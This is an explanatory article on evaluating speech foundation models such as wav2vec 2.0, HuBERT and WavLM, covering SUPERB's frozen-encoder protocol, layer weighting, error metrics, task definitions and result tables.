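# How speech foundation models are evaluated across tasks: SUPERB, SLUE and the multilingual, French and Indian-language benchmarks

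## Speech models, the tasks they serve and how errors are counted

A speech foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many hours of recorded speech, that other people reuse for many tasks. Automatic speech recognition turns a recording into text. Speaker verification decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and diarization works out who spoke when. Spoken language understanding extracts meaning from speech, such as what a caller wants or which people and places a sentence mentions. A benchmark compares models on tasks like these by fixing the recordings, the training procedure and the scoring rules in advance. The best known for speech is the Speech processing Universal PERformance Benchmark, which Yang, Chi and colleagues introduced in *SUPERB* (2021). Other benchmarks cover French, the languages of India and many languages at once.

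The tasks make conflicting demands on a model. A network for speaker verification should capture the voice regardless of the words, while a network for speech recognition should discard the voice and keep the words, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *WavLM* (2021). A model that serves both has to carry both kinds of information in its output. Only tests on many tasks can show whether any existing model does so.

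### From sound to vectors

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 per second for microphone speech. For decades engineers have converted that list into a more compact description before giving it to a recognizer. The usual choice is filterbank features (FBANK), which record how much energy the sound has in each frequency band from moment to moment. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this conversion.

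A program cuts the recording into frames 25 milliseconds long and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. Within so short a stretch the sound hardly changes. The program fades each frame out at its edges, because an abrupt cut would distort the next step, a Fourier transform that measures the energy at each frequency. A bank of triangular filters then adds up this energy into 80 or 128 bands. The filters follow the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch:

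mel(f) = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the interval from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the interval from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz covers only about 15. Low frequencies, which matter most for telling vowels apart, therefore get the finest resolution. The last step is to take the logarithm of each band's energy, which makes the result less sensitive to a speaker leaning towards the microphone. One second of speech becomes roughly 100 vectors of 80 numbers each.

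None of these steps is learned from data, so filterbank features are a natural baseline. A trained model that cannot beat them has gained nothing useful from its training. A further step produces mel frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), 39 numbers per frame that keep the detail most useful for telling speech sounds apart.

An encoder is the part of a speech model that learns to convert audio into vectors. The encoder in wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook AI model (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), starts from the raw waveform. Seven convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the signal, produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, then processes the sequence through 12 layers in the Base version and 24 in the Large version, so that each vector represents its moment in the context of the whole utterance.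 Every layer produces a full sequence of vectors, so benchmark designers have to decide which layer to use or whether to combine them all in a weighted sum.

### Training without transcripts

Older speech recognizers need thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which the great majority of the world's nearly 7,000 languages lack. Self-supervised learning gets around this by training a network on audio without transcripts, usually by hiding part of a recording and scoring the network's prediction of the missing part.

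In wav2vec 2.0 the exercise is multiple choice. The training program hides about 49% of the time steps, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, by putting the same placeholder vector in each hidden position before the Transformer sees the sequence. Separately, it rounds off the original vector at each step to one of a finite set of sound units (two codebooks of 320 entries, hence 102,400 possible pairs). For each hidden step the network must then pick the true unit out of a line-up that also holds 100 distractors. The distractors come from other hidden steps of the same utterance, so the speaker and the room are the same for every candidate. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

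loss = −ln [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/κ) ]

Here c is the Transformer's vector at the hidden step, q is the true unit, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. Cosine similarity, written sim, equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and κ is a constant of 0.1 that magnifies differences in similarity. A network that rates all candidates equally has a loss of ln 101, about 4.6, and the loss falls towards zero as the network rates the true unit further above the others. A second term in the training objective encourages the model to use all the codebook entries about equally often.

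This scheme has several delicate parts, including the choice of distractors and the extra term. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with plain classification. The method first sorts frames of speech into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each frame to the group whose average is closest. The network then learns to predict the group number of each hidden frame. In the first round, the method sorts MFCC vectors into 100 groups. In the second, it sorts vectors from the sixth layer of the first-round network into 500 groups and trains on the new group numbers.

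HuBERT's loss is computed only on hidden frames. The network could do well on visible frames by imitating the clustering program, but on hidden frames it has to use context, much as a reader guesses a missing word. The clusters used as labels need not match real speech sounds well, and Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones. HuBERT equalled or beat wav2vec 2.0 at speech recognition, with between ten minutes and 960 hours of transcribed speech for the final training stage.

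Both teams trained on LibriSpeech (960 hours) or Libri-Light (about 60,000 hours), two collections of English audiobooks read by volunteers, with one speaker at a time and little noise. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft thought this was why HuBERT brought little gain in separating overlapping voices, and they built WavLM to fix it. WavLM has the same training task as HuBERT, but in 20% of utterances the training program mixes background noise or a second speaker into less than half of the recording. The labels still come from the clean original, so the network has to follow the main speaker through the interference. The larger WavLM models also trained on more varied English audio, 94,000 hours in all, including podcasts, YouTube videos and speeches in the European Parliament.

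To see what the mixing contributed, Chen and colleagues retrained the Base model without it. Diarization error, roughly the share of speaking time that a system gets wrong, rose from 4.55% to 6.03%, slightly worse than HuBERT's 5.88%. Speech recognition did not get worse, with 6.08 word errors per hundred words without the mixing and 6.21 with it. The Base model's mixtures contained second speakers but no background noise, so the experiment supports training on overlapping voices but did not test the effect of noise.

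### Training on transcribed speech

OpenAI's Whisper, by contrast, learns from audio paired with text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying text. They call the supervision weak because nobody had checked the transcripts, though automatic filters removed many of the bad ones, including text that looked like the output of other recognizers. Whisper's encoder reads filterbank features in 30-second pieces. A second network, the decoder, then writes text one piece of a word at a time, after markers that specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate into English.

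A self-supervised encoder outputs vectors, and a further component must be trained on labelled examples to turn them into words. Whisper already has a decoder, so it can transcribe speech without further training. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) concludes from its results that the scale and diversity of the data can substitute for careful curation and elaborate training objectives.

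It is less clear whether a model built for transcription makes a good base for other tasks. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, counts both supervised and self-supervised models as speech foundation models. SUPERB's rules allow both, but Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, focus on self-supervised models, arguing that the representations supervised models learn transfer poorly to tasks they were not trained on.

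### Counting errors

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the system's output with a correct human transcript using as few corrections as possible, then counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

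Suppose a speaker says "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a system returns "the kwick brown fox jump over lazy".

| Correct | the | quick | brown | fox | jumps | over | the | lazy | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | the | kwick | brown | fox | jump | over | – | lazy | – |
| Error | | substitution | | | substitution | | deletion | | deletion |

Four errors over nine words give a rate of 44.4%, and MeetEval, an open-source scoring tool, returns the same figure for this pair. Insertions can raise the rate above 100%, so a system that transcribes "yes" as "yes it is" scores 200%.

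The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to single characters. Here it is 11 errors over 43 characters, including spaces, or 25.6%. It penalizes near misses such as "jump" less than the word error rate does, and it is the usual measure for Mandarin. The phone error rate (PER) counts phones, the individual sounds of speech, so the "c" of "cougar" and the "k" of "cook" are the same unit. Lower is better for all three rates.

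An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which recordings were used. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, list rough rates for strong systems around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks, 11% on recorded meetings and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones. The rate also depends on spelling conventions. If a system writes "I am" where the transcript has "I'm", the formula counts two errors even though the meaning is the same, so researchers normalize both texts before scoring. Radford and colleagues found that their own normalizer cut the word error rate by up to half on several datasets. They also warned that it might favour Whisper's style because they had developed it by inspecting Whisper's mistakes.

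Tasks with one label per recording, such as identifying the speaker, mostly use accuracy. Tasks that involve finding items in speech, such as names, usually use F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that the system found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If speech contains 12 names and a system marks 8, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6. Higher scores are better. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a system cannot score well by marking everything or only its most confident prediction.

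### Frozen or fine-tuned, pipeline or end-to-end

Researchers commonly use an encoder in two ways. In frozen use, they leave the encoder unchanged and train only a prediction head, a small network that turns the encoder's vectors into the answer for one task. In fine-tuning, they also train the encoder on the task. For speech recognition, Baevski and colleagues added a single layer that outputs a letter or a blank at every time step. Repeated letters are then merged and blanks dropped, so that "d i i n blank n e r" becomes "dinner". They trained this layer alone for the first 10,000 updates and then trained the Transformer as well, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the Large model reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean LibriSpeech. Frozen use takes far less computing power. One graphics processor is enough for every SUPERB task, according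 to Yang and colleagues (2024), whereas the official recipe for fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Large needs four to eight. Frozen use is also a better measure of what the encoder learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues object, however, that a frozen test cannot show how well a model could perform after full training.

A system for tasks beyond transcription can be either a pipeline or end-to-end. A pipeline first runs speech recognition, then gives the transcript to a text model, which might pick out the names or classify the request. An end-to-end system maps the audio to the answer without a separate transcript. Pipelines benefit from the enormous amount of text available for training language models, but the text model cannot recover a misheard name or anything that only the tone of voice conveyed. Pasad found that end-to-end systems built on speech foundation models can beat pipelines at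 finding names in speech.

### Comparison before SUPERB

By 2020 there were many self-supervised speech models but no common way to rank them. Yang and colleagues (2024) give three examples of how evaluations differed. Researchers had fine-tuned the whole wav2vec 2.0 model for speech recognition on LibriSpeech. They had scored TERA, which reconstructs masked filterbank features, inside an older type of recognition system built with the PyTorch-Kaldi toolkit. They had tested APC, which predicts future filterbank frames from past ones, by measuring how well a simple linear classifier could tell phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) apart using its output.

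A phoneme classification score cannot be converted into a word error rate. Even when two teams report the same metric on the same recordings, the components used with the encoder can determine the result. In Baevski and colleagues' tables, the same Base model, fine-tuned on ten minutes of speech, had a word error rate of 9.1% on clean LibriSpeech when a simple language model helped choose the words and 6.9% with a stronger one. Most models had also been tested on few tasks. The original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT papers covered only speech recognition and the closely related task of phoneme recognition, which could not show whether the models were useful for recognizing speakers or emotions.

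Researchers working on text had already addressed this problem with GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which tests every model on the same set of tasks. Yang and colleagues cited it in 2021 as the kind of benchmark that speech lacked. Two earlier speech efforts partly filled the gap. The ZeroSpeech challenges measure an encoder's output directly, for example by checking whether it represents two recordings of the same sound more similarly than recordings of different sounds, so they do not train a prediction head for any practical task. A benchmark of non-semantic speech tasks tested practical uses but left out content recognition tasks such as speech recognition.

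## How SUPERB tests a frozen model

SUPERB tests every encoder the same way. It freezes the encoder, trains a small prediction head on the encoder's output for one task, and takes the head's score on unseen recordings as the encoder's score for that task. It repeats this with a new head for each of the 15 tasks.

With the encoder frozen, one graphics processor can train any of the heads, even on a Large model. Yang and colleagues argue in their 2024 evaluation that few university groups have the resources to fine-tune an encoder on 15 tasks with eight processors for each, and that requiring this would keep people from adopting the benchmark. Identical heads and training recipes also make the scores easier to interpret, since a gain should come from the encoder and not from the way someone fine-tuned it.

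The organizers also wanted open data. Researchers usually measure phoneme recognition on TIMIT, which is not free, so SUPERB uses LibriSpeech instead, although this left no earlier results to compare with. The organizers also wanted the tasks to need few labels. The speech recognition head is trained on 100 of LibriSpeech's 960 hours. Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, has 60 utterances per target voice, or three to four minutes. Some tasks use much more labelled training speech, with 318 hours for speaker identification and 428 for translation.

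### From audio to a single sequence of vectors

The SUPERB Challenge, a competition on newly recorded and unreleased data, accepts any model that turns audio into layers of vectors. The organizers' template requires the model to take waveforms sampled at 16,000 hertz and return one sequence of vectors per layer, all of the same shape. Entrants may process this output differently for each task, for instance by changing the number of vectors per second, but it must all come from a single model. They must also state the model's frame rate so that the software can align vectors with labels in tasks such as diarization, which need a label for every moment.

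For a ten-second recording, wav2vec 2.0 Base produces about 500 vectors of 768 numbers at each of its 12 layers. Earlier evaluations commonly kept only the last layer. Yang and colleagues kept them all, because research on the text model BERT had found different kinds of information in different layers. They then combine the layers in a weighted sum:

h̃ₜ = Σₗ αₗ hₗₜ, with every αₗ ≥ 0 and Σₗ αₗ = 1

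Here hₗₜ is the vector from layer l at time step t, αₗ is the weight of that layer, and h̃ₜ is the combined vector that the prediction head receives. A softmax function keeps the weights within these limits. It starts from one unrestricted number wₗ per layer and computes

αₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

If a model had three layers with w equal to 0, 1 and 2, the weights would be about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Training adjusts the w values together with the head, so a 12-layer encoder adds only 12 trainable numbers. Each task has its own weights, which are the same for every recording and time step.

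### The prediction heads

The heads range from two linear layers to a complete speech synthesizer.

| Prediction head | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linear layers with averaging over time | Keyword spotting, speaker identification, emotion recognition, intent classification |
| Two linear layers at each time step, with CTC | Phoneme recognition |
| 2-layer BLSTM with CTC | Speech recognition, the same on unfamiliar kinds of speech, slot filling (extracting details such as a destination) |
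| x-vector network | Speaker verification |
| 1-layer LSTM | Diarization |
| 3-layer BLSTM | Separating two voices, removing noise |
| 3-layer Transformer encoder and decoder | Translation |
| Tacotron 2 speech synthesizer, one per target voice | Voice conversion |
| Dynamic time warping, nothing trained | Query by example (finding a spoken search term in recordings) |

The simplest head handles tasks with one label per recording. According to the documentation of S3PRL, the toolkit used to run the benchmark, a linear layer first reduces each of the encoder's vectors to 256 numbers, whatever their original size. Mean pooling then averages these vectors over time into one for the whole recording, and a second linear layer turns that into a score per class. For keyword spotting, which has 12 classes, the head has about 200,000 trainable parameters, compared with 95 million frozen ones in wav2vec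 2.0 Base. The head has no nonlinear step, so it can succeed only if a linear combination of the encoder's numbers already separates the classes.

Speech recognition produces a sequence of letters, but the transcripts used for training don't show when each letter occurs, so SUPERB uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), with the same letters and blanks as the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. CTC merges repeated letters and then drops blanks, which means many step-by-step sequences yield the same transcript. With three time steps, the transcript "ab" can come from aab, abb, ab–, a–b or –ab, where the dash is a blank. CTC adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the total. Training therefore makes the right transcript more probable without anyone marking where each sound begins. SUPERB also uses CTC for phoneme recognition, because automatically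 generated boundaries can be inaccurate.

The phoneme head processes each vector separately. The BLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) runs over the sequence forwards and backwards, so each letter can depend on the sounds around it. During the BLSTM's training, SpecAugment hides random parts of the input to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples.

Speaker verification may involve speakers who are not in the training data, so the system can't choose from a fixed list. The x-vector network learns to summarize a recording of any length in 512 numbers by training to classify the speakers in the training data. For the test, the software ignores the classifier and compares the summaries of two recordings by cosine similarity. A high value suggests that the speaker is the same.

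Query by example has no trained head. The system scores each search term against each recording with dynamic time warping, which aligns two vector sequences so that the total distance between matched vectors is smallest. The sequences can run at different speeds, so one vector may match several where a speaker was slower. The evaluators choose only the distance measure and the encoder layer, picking the best pair on a separate set of queries before the test. The task uses a single layer because a weighted sum of layers would have to be trained.

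SUPERB uses the same head for every encoder on a given task, so the comparison is fair only for that head. Yang and colleagues warn that the encoders might rank differently with another head.

### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

The learning rate sets how far training moves the parameters at each update. Yang and colleagues search for the best value separately for each encoder, in powers of ten from 1e-1 to 1e-7. Their speaker identification results show why they search separately. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and "failed" marks runs that produced no valid number.

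| Encoder | 1e-1 | 1e-2 | 1e-3 | 1e-4 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | failed | 74.28 | 75.18 | 66.72 |
| HuBERT Base | 81.42 | 81.01 | 70.09 | 67.37 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | failed | 84.38 | 86.15 | 82.71 |
| HuBERT Large | failed | 86.94 | 90.33 | 86.94 |

At a learning rate of 1e-3, wav2vec 2.0 Base beats HuBERT Base by five points. The two are less than a point apart at the default rate, and HuBERT Base leads by six points when each model uses its best rate. Intent classification is less sensitive to the rate, with scores differing by at most about two points between 1e-3 and 1e-4. A new encoder tested only at the default rate may therefore score several points too low in a comparison with published results.

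### The S3PRL toolkit

The official code for the benchmark is part of S3PRL, an open-source toolkit that can also train several self-supervised models from scratch. According to its project page, *Self-Supervised Speech Pre-training and Representation Learning Toolkit*, S3PRL started in October 2019 and added support for SUPERB in June 2021. The toolkit loads most published speech encoders through one interface, so a researcher can switch between them by changing a name.

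SUPERB's developers have kept some older recipes so that scores remain comparable. They later wrote better recipes for separating voices and removing noise, but ask people who run the benchmark to use the original ones. The toolkit is now in maintenance mode, and since 2024 the developers have accepted new encoders but no other new features.

Researchers have also used the procedure outside the toolkit. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) compares six frozen encoders with the same kind of weighted sum, on the grounds that choosing one layer in advance could bias the comparison. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) builds on the frozen weighted sum to transcribe Saudi and Gulf Arabic. Its encoder has about 305 million parameters and comes from Google's multimodal Gemma 4, so the method also works on part of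 a general AI assistant.

### All layers against the last layer

Yang and colleagues tested the weighted sum by also training heads on the last layer alone and comparing the scores for eight encoders on five tasks. The difference was largest for wav2vec 2.0 Base. The table gives error rates for phoneme recognition, where lower is better, and accuracies in the other rows.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 Base, last layer | wav2vec 2.0 Base, weighted sum | HuBERT Base, last layer | HuBERT Base, weighted sum |
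|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition (error) | 28.37 | 5.74 | 6.85 | 5.41 |
| Keyword spotting | 92.31 | 96.23 | 95.98 | 96.30 |
| Speaker identification | 45.62 | 75.18 | 64.84 | 81.42 |
| Intent classification | 58.34 | 92.35 | 95.94 | 98.34 |
| Emotion recognition | 56.93 | 63.43 | 62.94 | 64.92 |

With the last layer alone, wav2vec 2.0 Base makes four times as many phone errors as HuBERT Base, but with the weighted sum the two are nearly level. In speaker identification, the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Base scores well below that of APC, an older model with only 4 million parameters (45.62% against 59.79%). With the weighted sum, wav2vec 2.0 Base scores higher than APC (75.18% against 60.42%). The weighted sum did worse than the last layer in six of the 40 comparisons, and never by more than 1.7 points.

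*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) helps explain why wav2vec 2.0's last layer is so poor. It compares the layers of 11 models with the input to the Transformer. In wav2vec 2.0, the middle layers move away from the input and the final layers resemble it again, while information about phones and words peaks in between. This fits the training task, in which the network must pick out units that come from that input. HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels instead, and its phone and word information lies nearer the top.

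Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, measured how evenly each layer's vectors spread over the available dimensions. The spread stayed high across layers in most models, but in wav2vec 2.0 Base it fell at layer 11 almost to the level of plain spectrogram features. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suspect that rounding to a fixed set of sound units during pretraining caused the drop, but cannot rule out other causes.

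### Different layers for different tasks

Yang and colleagues also trained heads on single layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2vec, which learns by predicting the vectors of a second "teacher" network. Because each layer requires its own training run, they tested only the odd-numbered layers on five tasks. The lower layers were best for removing noise, though the differences were small for wav2vec 2.0. The middle layers were best for speaker identification, somewhat higher ones for emotion recognition and still higher ones for phoneme recognition. No single layer was competitive on all five tasks, so a benchmark that uses only the last layer favours encoders whose last layer suits the chosen tasks.

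A single layer sometimes does better than the weighted sum, as in speaker identification with the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and in emotion recognition with wav2vec 2.0 Large. Pasad and colleagues found the same in speech recognition, using SUPERB's head and data. For three of the encoders they tested, the best single layer improved on the weighted sum by 4 to 9% in relative terms. The best layer was never one of the last two layers.

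In principle, a weighted sum can match any single layer by giving it nearly all the weight. When it scores lower, training has probably either missed the best weights or found weights that suit the training recordings better than the test recordings. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier results on fake-audio detection that point towards the second explanation. On recordings from a different source than the training data, layer 6 of the multilingual encoder XLS-R had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 9.8% for a method that pools all layers. This is only indirect evidence about SUPERB, because that method is more elaborate than SUPERB's weighted sum.

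Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum as the default because the advantage of single layers varied from encoder to encoder, and because the weighted sum needs one training run, while testing each layer of a 24-layer model separately takes 24.

### What the learned weights reveal

Training assigns a weight to every layer, and researchers often use these weights to judge which layers of an encoder hold the information for a task. One problem is that the weights also depend on the scale of each layer's values. In the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer's values are much smaller than those of the other layers, and its weight is extremely large. In wav2vec 2.0 that layer holds little useful information, so part of its weight only compensates for the small values.

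To remove this effect, Yang and colleagues rescaled every layer to a common range and trained again. They then ranked the layers by weight and by single-layer performance, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Task | Correlation between layer weight and layer performance |
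|---|---|
| Removing noise | 0.711 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.371 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 |

The weights were a fair guide to the best layer only for removing noise. For speaker identification, they did not identify the best layer of either wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large, and for voice conversion, layers with more weight tended to perform worse. Pasad and colleagues found a higher average correlation, 0.66, over ten combinations of task and encoder. A general measure of how much a layer's vectors reveal about the word being spoken had a correlation of 0.90, even though it ignores the task. The layers that receive high weights can also change between training runs, as they did for one fake-audio detector described in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R* (2026).

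### Why voice conversion needs a single layer

In SUPERB's voice conversion system, the encoder replaces the first half of a conventional system and supplies the content of a sentence. A synthesizer trained only on the target speaker's recordings then produces the new speech. Ideally, the encoder's vectors carry the words but no information about the speaker. If they also carry the voice, the synthesizer learns to rely on it, and speech converted from another speaker keeps traces of the original voice. A weighted sum over all layers makes this more likely because some layers contain a lot of speaker information.

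The final layers of Data2vec Large come closest to the ideal. They gave a phone error rate of 2.58%, while a speaker identification head found the right speaker only 7.38% of the time. The model's best single layer also gave the best conversion of any encoder tested, with a mel-cepstral distortion (a distance between the converted speech and a reference recording) of 6.75, against 7.02 for the weighted sum. Using the best single layer instead of the weighted sum also improved HuBERT Large from 7.22 to 7.06 and WavLM Large from 7.30 to 7.06, which closed the gap between them.

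Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing voice conversion layer by layer and keeping the weighted sum for all other tasks except query by example. Their main results still use the weighted sum for voice conversion, so every encoder scores somewhat worse on that task than it could.

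## What SUPERB's fifteen tasks measure and which models led

Yang and colleagues chose SUPERB's tasks from those on which researchers most often reported results at Interspeech 2020, a large annual speech conference. The first ten came out in 2021, and each requires a discrete decision, such as a word, a speaker's name or a match. *SUPERB-SG* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) added five more because most of the first ten were simple classification problems or needed only a shallow grasp of meaning. Models produce text in two of the new tasks and sound in the other three.

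The table lists all fifteen tasks, with the hours of training speech in brackets. Arrows show whether higher (↑) or lower (↓) values of each metric are better.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | Audiobook sentence | Phonemes | LibriSpeech (100) | Phone error rate ↓ |
| Speech recognition | Audiobook sentence | Words | LibriSpeech (100) | Word error rate ↓ |
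| Recognition of unfamiliar speech | Spanish, Mandarin or Arabic sentence, or informal English conversation | Words | Common Voice, Santa Barbara Corpus (11 to 31 each) | Average error rate ↓ |
| Keyword spotting | Short clip | One of ten keywords, "unknown" or silence | Speech Commands (14) | Accuracy ↑ |
| Query by example | Spoken term and a recording | Score for a match | QUESST 2014, English part (no training) | MTWV ↑ |
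| Speaker identification | One recording | A speaker from a fixed list | VoxCeleb1 (318) | Accuracy ↑ |
| Speaker verification | Two recordings | Same speaker or not | VoxCeleb1 (340) | Equal error rate ↓ |
| Diarization | Two voices mixed with noise | Who speaks at each moment | LibriMix (56) | Diarization error rate ↓ |
| Emotion recognition | One utterance | Neutral, happy, sad or angry | IEMOCAP (about 4.5) | Accuracy ↑ |
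| Intent classification | Spoken command | Action, object and location | Fluent Speech Commands (15) | Accuracy ↑ |
| Slot filling | Spoken request | Details and their types | Audio SNIPS (83) | F1 ↑, character error rate ↓ |
| Translation | English sentence | German text | CoVoST 2 (428) | BLEU ↑ |
| Voice conversion | Sentence by any speaker | Same sentence in a target voice | Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 (3 to 4 minutes per voice) | Mel-cepstral distortion ↓, word error rate ↓, acceptance rate ↑ |
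| Separating two voices | Two people talking at once | Each voice alone | LibriMix (43) | SI-SDRi ↑ |
| Removing noise | Noisy recording | Clean recording | Voicebank-DEMAND (9) | PESQ ↑, STOI ↑ |

### Content tasks

Phoneme recognition and speech recognition use the same audiobook recordings. The phoneme head classifies one vector at a time, so a low error rate means that the sounds of speech are easy to extract from the encoder's output. Speech recognition also requires spelling and is closer to a real application. The two tasks can rank models differently. In 2021, APC had a lower phoneme error rate than TERA (41.98% against 49.17%) but a higher word error rate (21.28% against 18.17%).

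Keyword spotting simulates a device that waits for a command such as "Hey Siri" and ignores everything else, so its classes include "unknown". In query by example, the system searches about four and a half hours of recordings for a spoken term. The metric, maximum term-weighted value (MTWV), is 1 minus both the share of occurrences the system misses and a weighted share of false alarms, at the threshold that gives the highest score. A perfect search scores 1, and a system that returns nothing scores 0.

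HuBERT Base had the best MTWV in 2021, 0.0736. Yang and colleagues got 0.052 with the usual input for this task, phoneme probabilities from a supervised recognizer. Both results are much closer to 0, the score for a search that finds nothing, than to a perfect score of 1.

### Speaker tasks

Speaker identification asks the system to choose from a fixed list of speakers, all of whom appear in the training data. Speaker verification is closer to a voice login, because the system decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker and the speakers may be new. It accepts a pair when the similarity between the recordings exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. At an equal error rate of 5%, the system accepts 5% of the pairs with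 different speakers and rejects 5% of the pairs with the same speaker.

The diarization error rate is the time in which a system misses speech, reports speech that is not there or attributes speech to the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. Thirty seconds of such errors in ten minutes of speech is a rate of 5%. SUPERB tests diarization on artificial mixtures of two LibriSpeech readers with added noise. A good score shows that the encoder can keep two overlapping voices apart, but a system needs other abilities too to handle a long meeting with many people.

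### Emotion and meaning

The emotion data come from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. Yang and colleagues keep only four emotions of roughly similar frequency and average the accuracy over five rounds, each tested on a different held-out part of the data. A good score suggests that the encoder retains tone of voice, although the words of an utterance can also reveal the emotion.

In intent classification, a command such as "turn on the lights in the kitchen" has an action, an object and a location, and an answer counts only if all three are right. In slot filling, the system identifies the type of each detail in a sentence. For "Find me a flight from Paris to New York", it has to label Paris as the origin and New York as the destination. The prediction head writes out the whole sentence with a special marker before and after each detail, so the task becomes a form of speech recognition.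 F1 measures whether the types are right, and the character error rate measures the spelling of the details. Many of these are names, so spelling errors are common. HuBERT Large had a character error rate of 21.76% on slot filling, while it got only 3.62% of words wrong in ordinary speech recognition. The speech in Audio SNIPS, the slot-filling dataset, is synthetic, with American accents for training and other accents for testing.

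Translation is the most demanding of the meaning tasks because the head has to produce German text from English audio. It is scored with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in the output with those in a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Tasks that produce sound

To separate voices and remove noise, the head predicts a mask that sets how much energy to keep at each frequency and moment. The software then applies the mask to the original recording, so the encoder's vectors affect the output only through the mask.

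The metric for separation, SI-SDRi, measures how much the ratio of the wanted voice's energy to the energy of everything else improves, in decibels and corrected for loudness. A 10-decibel improvement means the unwanted part has become ten times weaker relative to the voice. For noise removal, PESQ estimates how listeners would rate the sound, with a maximum of about 4.5, and STOI estimates intelligibility, which SUPERB reports out of 100.

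Voice conversion has three metrics. Mel-cepstral distortion is the average distance, in decibels, between the spectral shape of the converted speech and that of a reference recording by the target speaker. Word error rate, computed with a ready-made speech recognizer, shows how well the words were preserved. The third metric is how often a ready-made speaker verification system accepts the converted speech as the target speaker's. Yang and colleagues treat the distortion as the main metric because earlier research found that it follows human judgements of naturalness and similarity much better than the other two.

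### HuBERT and filterbanks, 2021–2022

The next table compares filterbank features with models that led the benchmark at different times. The filterbank and HuBERT figures come from the 2021 and 2022 benchmark papers. The WavLM and SPEAR figures come from *SPEAR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from SUPERB's. SPEAR Large was trained only on speech, while the larger SPEAR XLarge was also trained on music and everyday sounds.

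| Task and metric | Filterbanks | HuBERT Large | WavLM Large | SPEAR Large | SPEAR XLarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition (error) ↓ | 82.01 | 3.53 | 3.06 | 2.56 | 2.92 |
| Speech recognition (error) ↓ | 23.18 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| Unfamiliar speech (error) ↓ | 63.58 | 44.08 | 32.27 | 31.66 | 30.51 |
| Keyword spotting ↑ | 8.63 | 95.29 | 97.86 | 97.88 | 98.12 |
| Query by example (MTWV) ↑ | 0.0058 | 0.0353 | 0.0886 | 0.0768 | 0.0745 |
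| Speaker identification ↑ | 0.1 | 90.33 | 95.49 | 95.55 | 96.34 |
| Speaker verification (error) ↓ | 9.56 | 5.98 | 3.77 | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Diarization (error) ↓ | 10.05 | 5.75 | 3.24 | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| Emotion recognition ↑ | 35.39 | 67.62 | 70.62 | 72.10 | 73.29 |
| Intent classification ↑ | 9.10 | 98.76 | 99.31 | 99.44 | 99.60 |
| Slot filling (F1) ↑ | 69.64 | 89.81 | 92.21 | 92.25 | 92.86 |
| Translation (BLEU) ↑ | 2.32 | 20.01 | 26.57 | 26.20 | 26.66 |
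| Voice conversion (distortion) ↓ | 8.47 | 7.22 | 7.30 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Separating two voices (SI-SDRi) ↑ | 9.23 | 10.45 | 11.19 | 11.67 | 11.73 |
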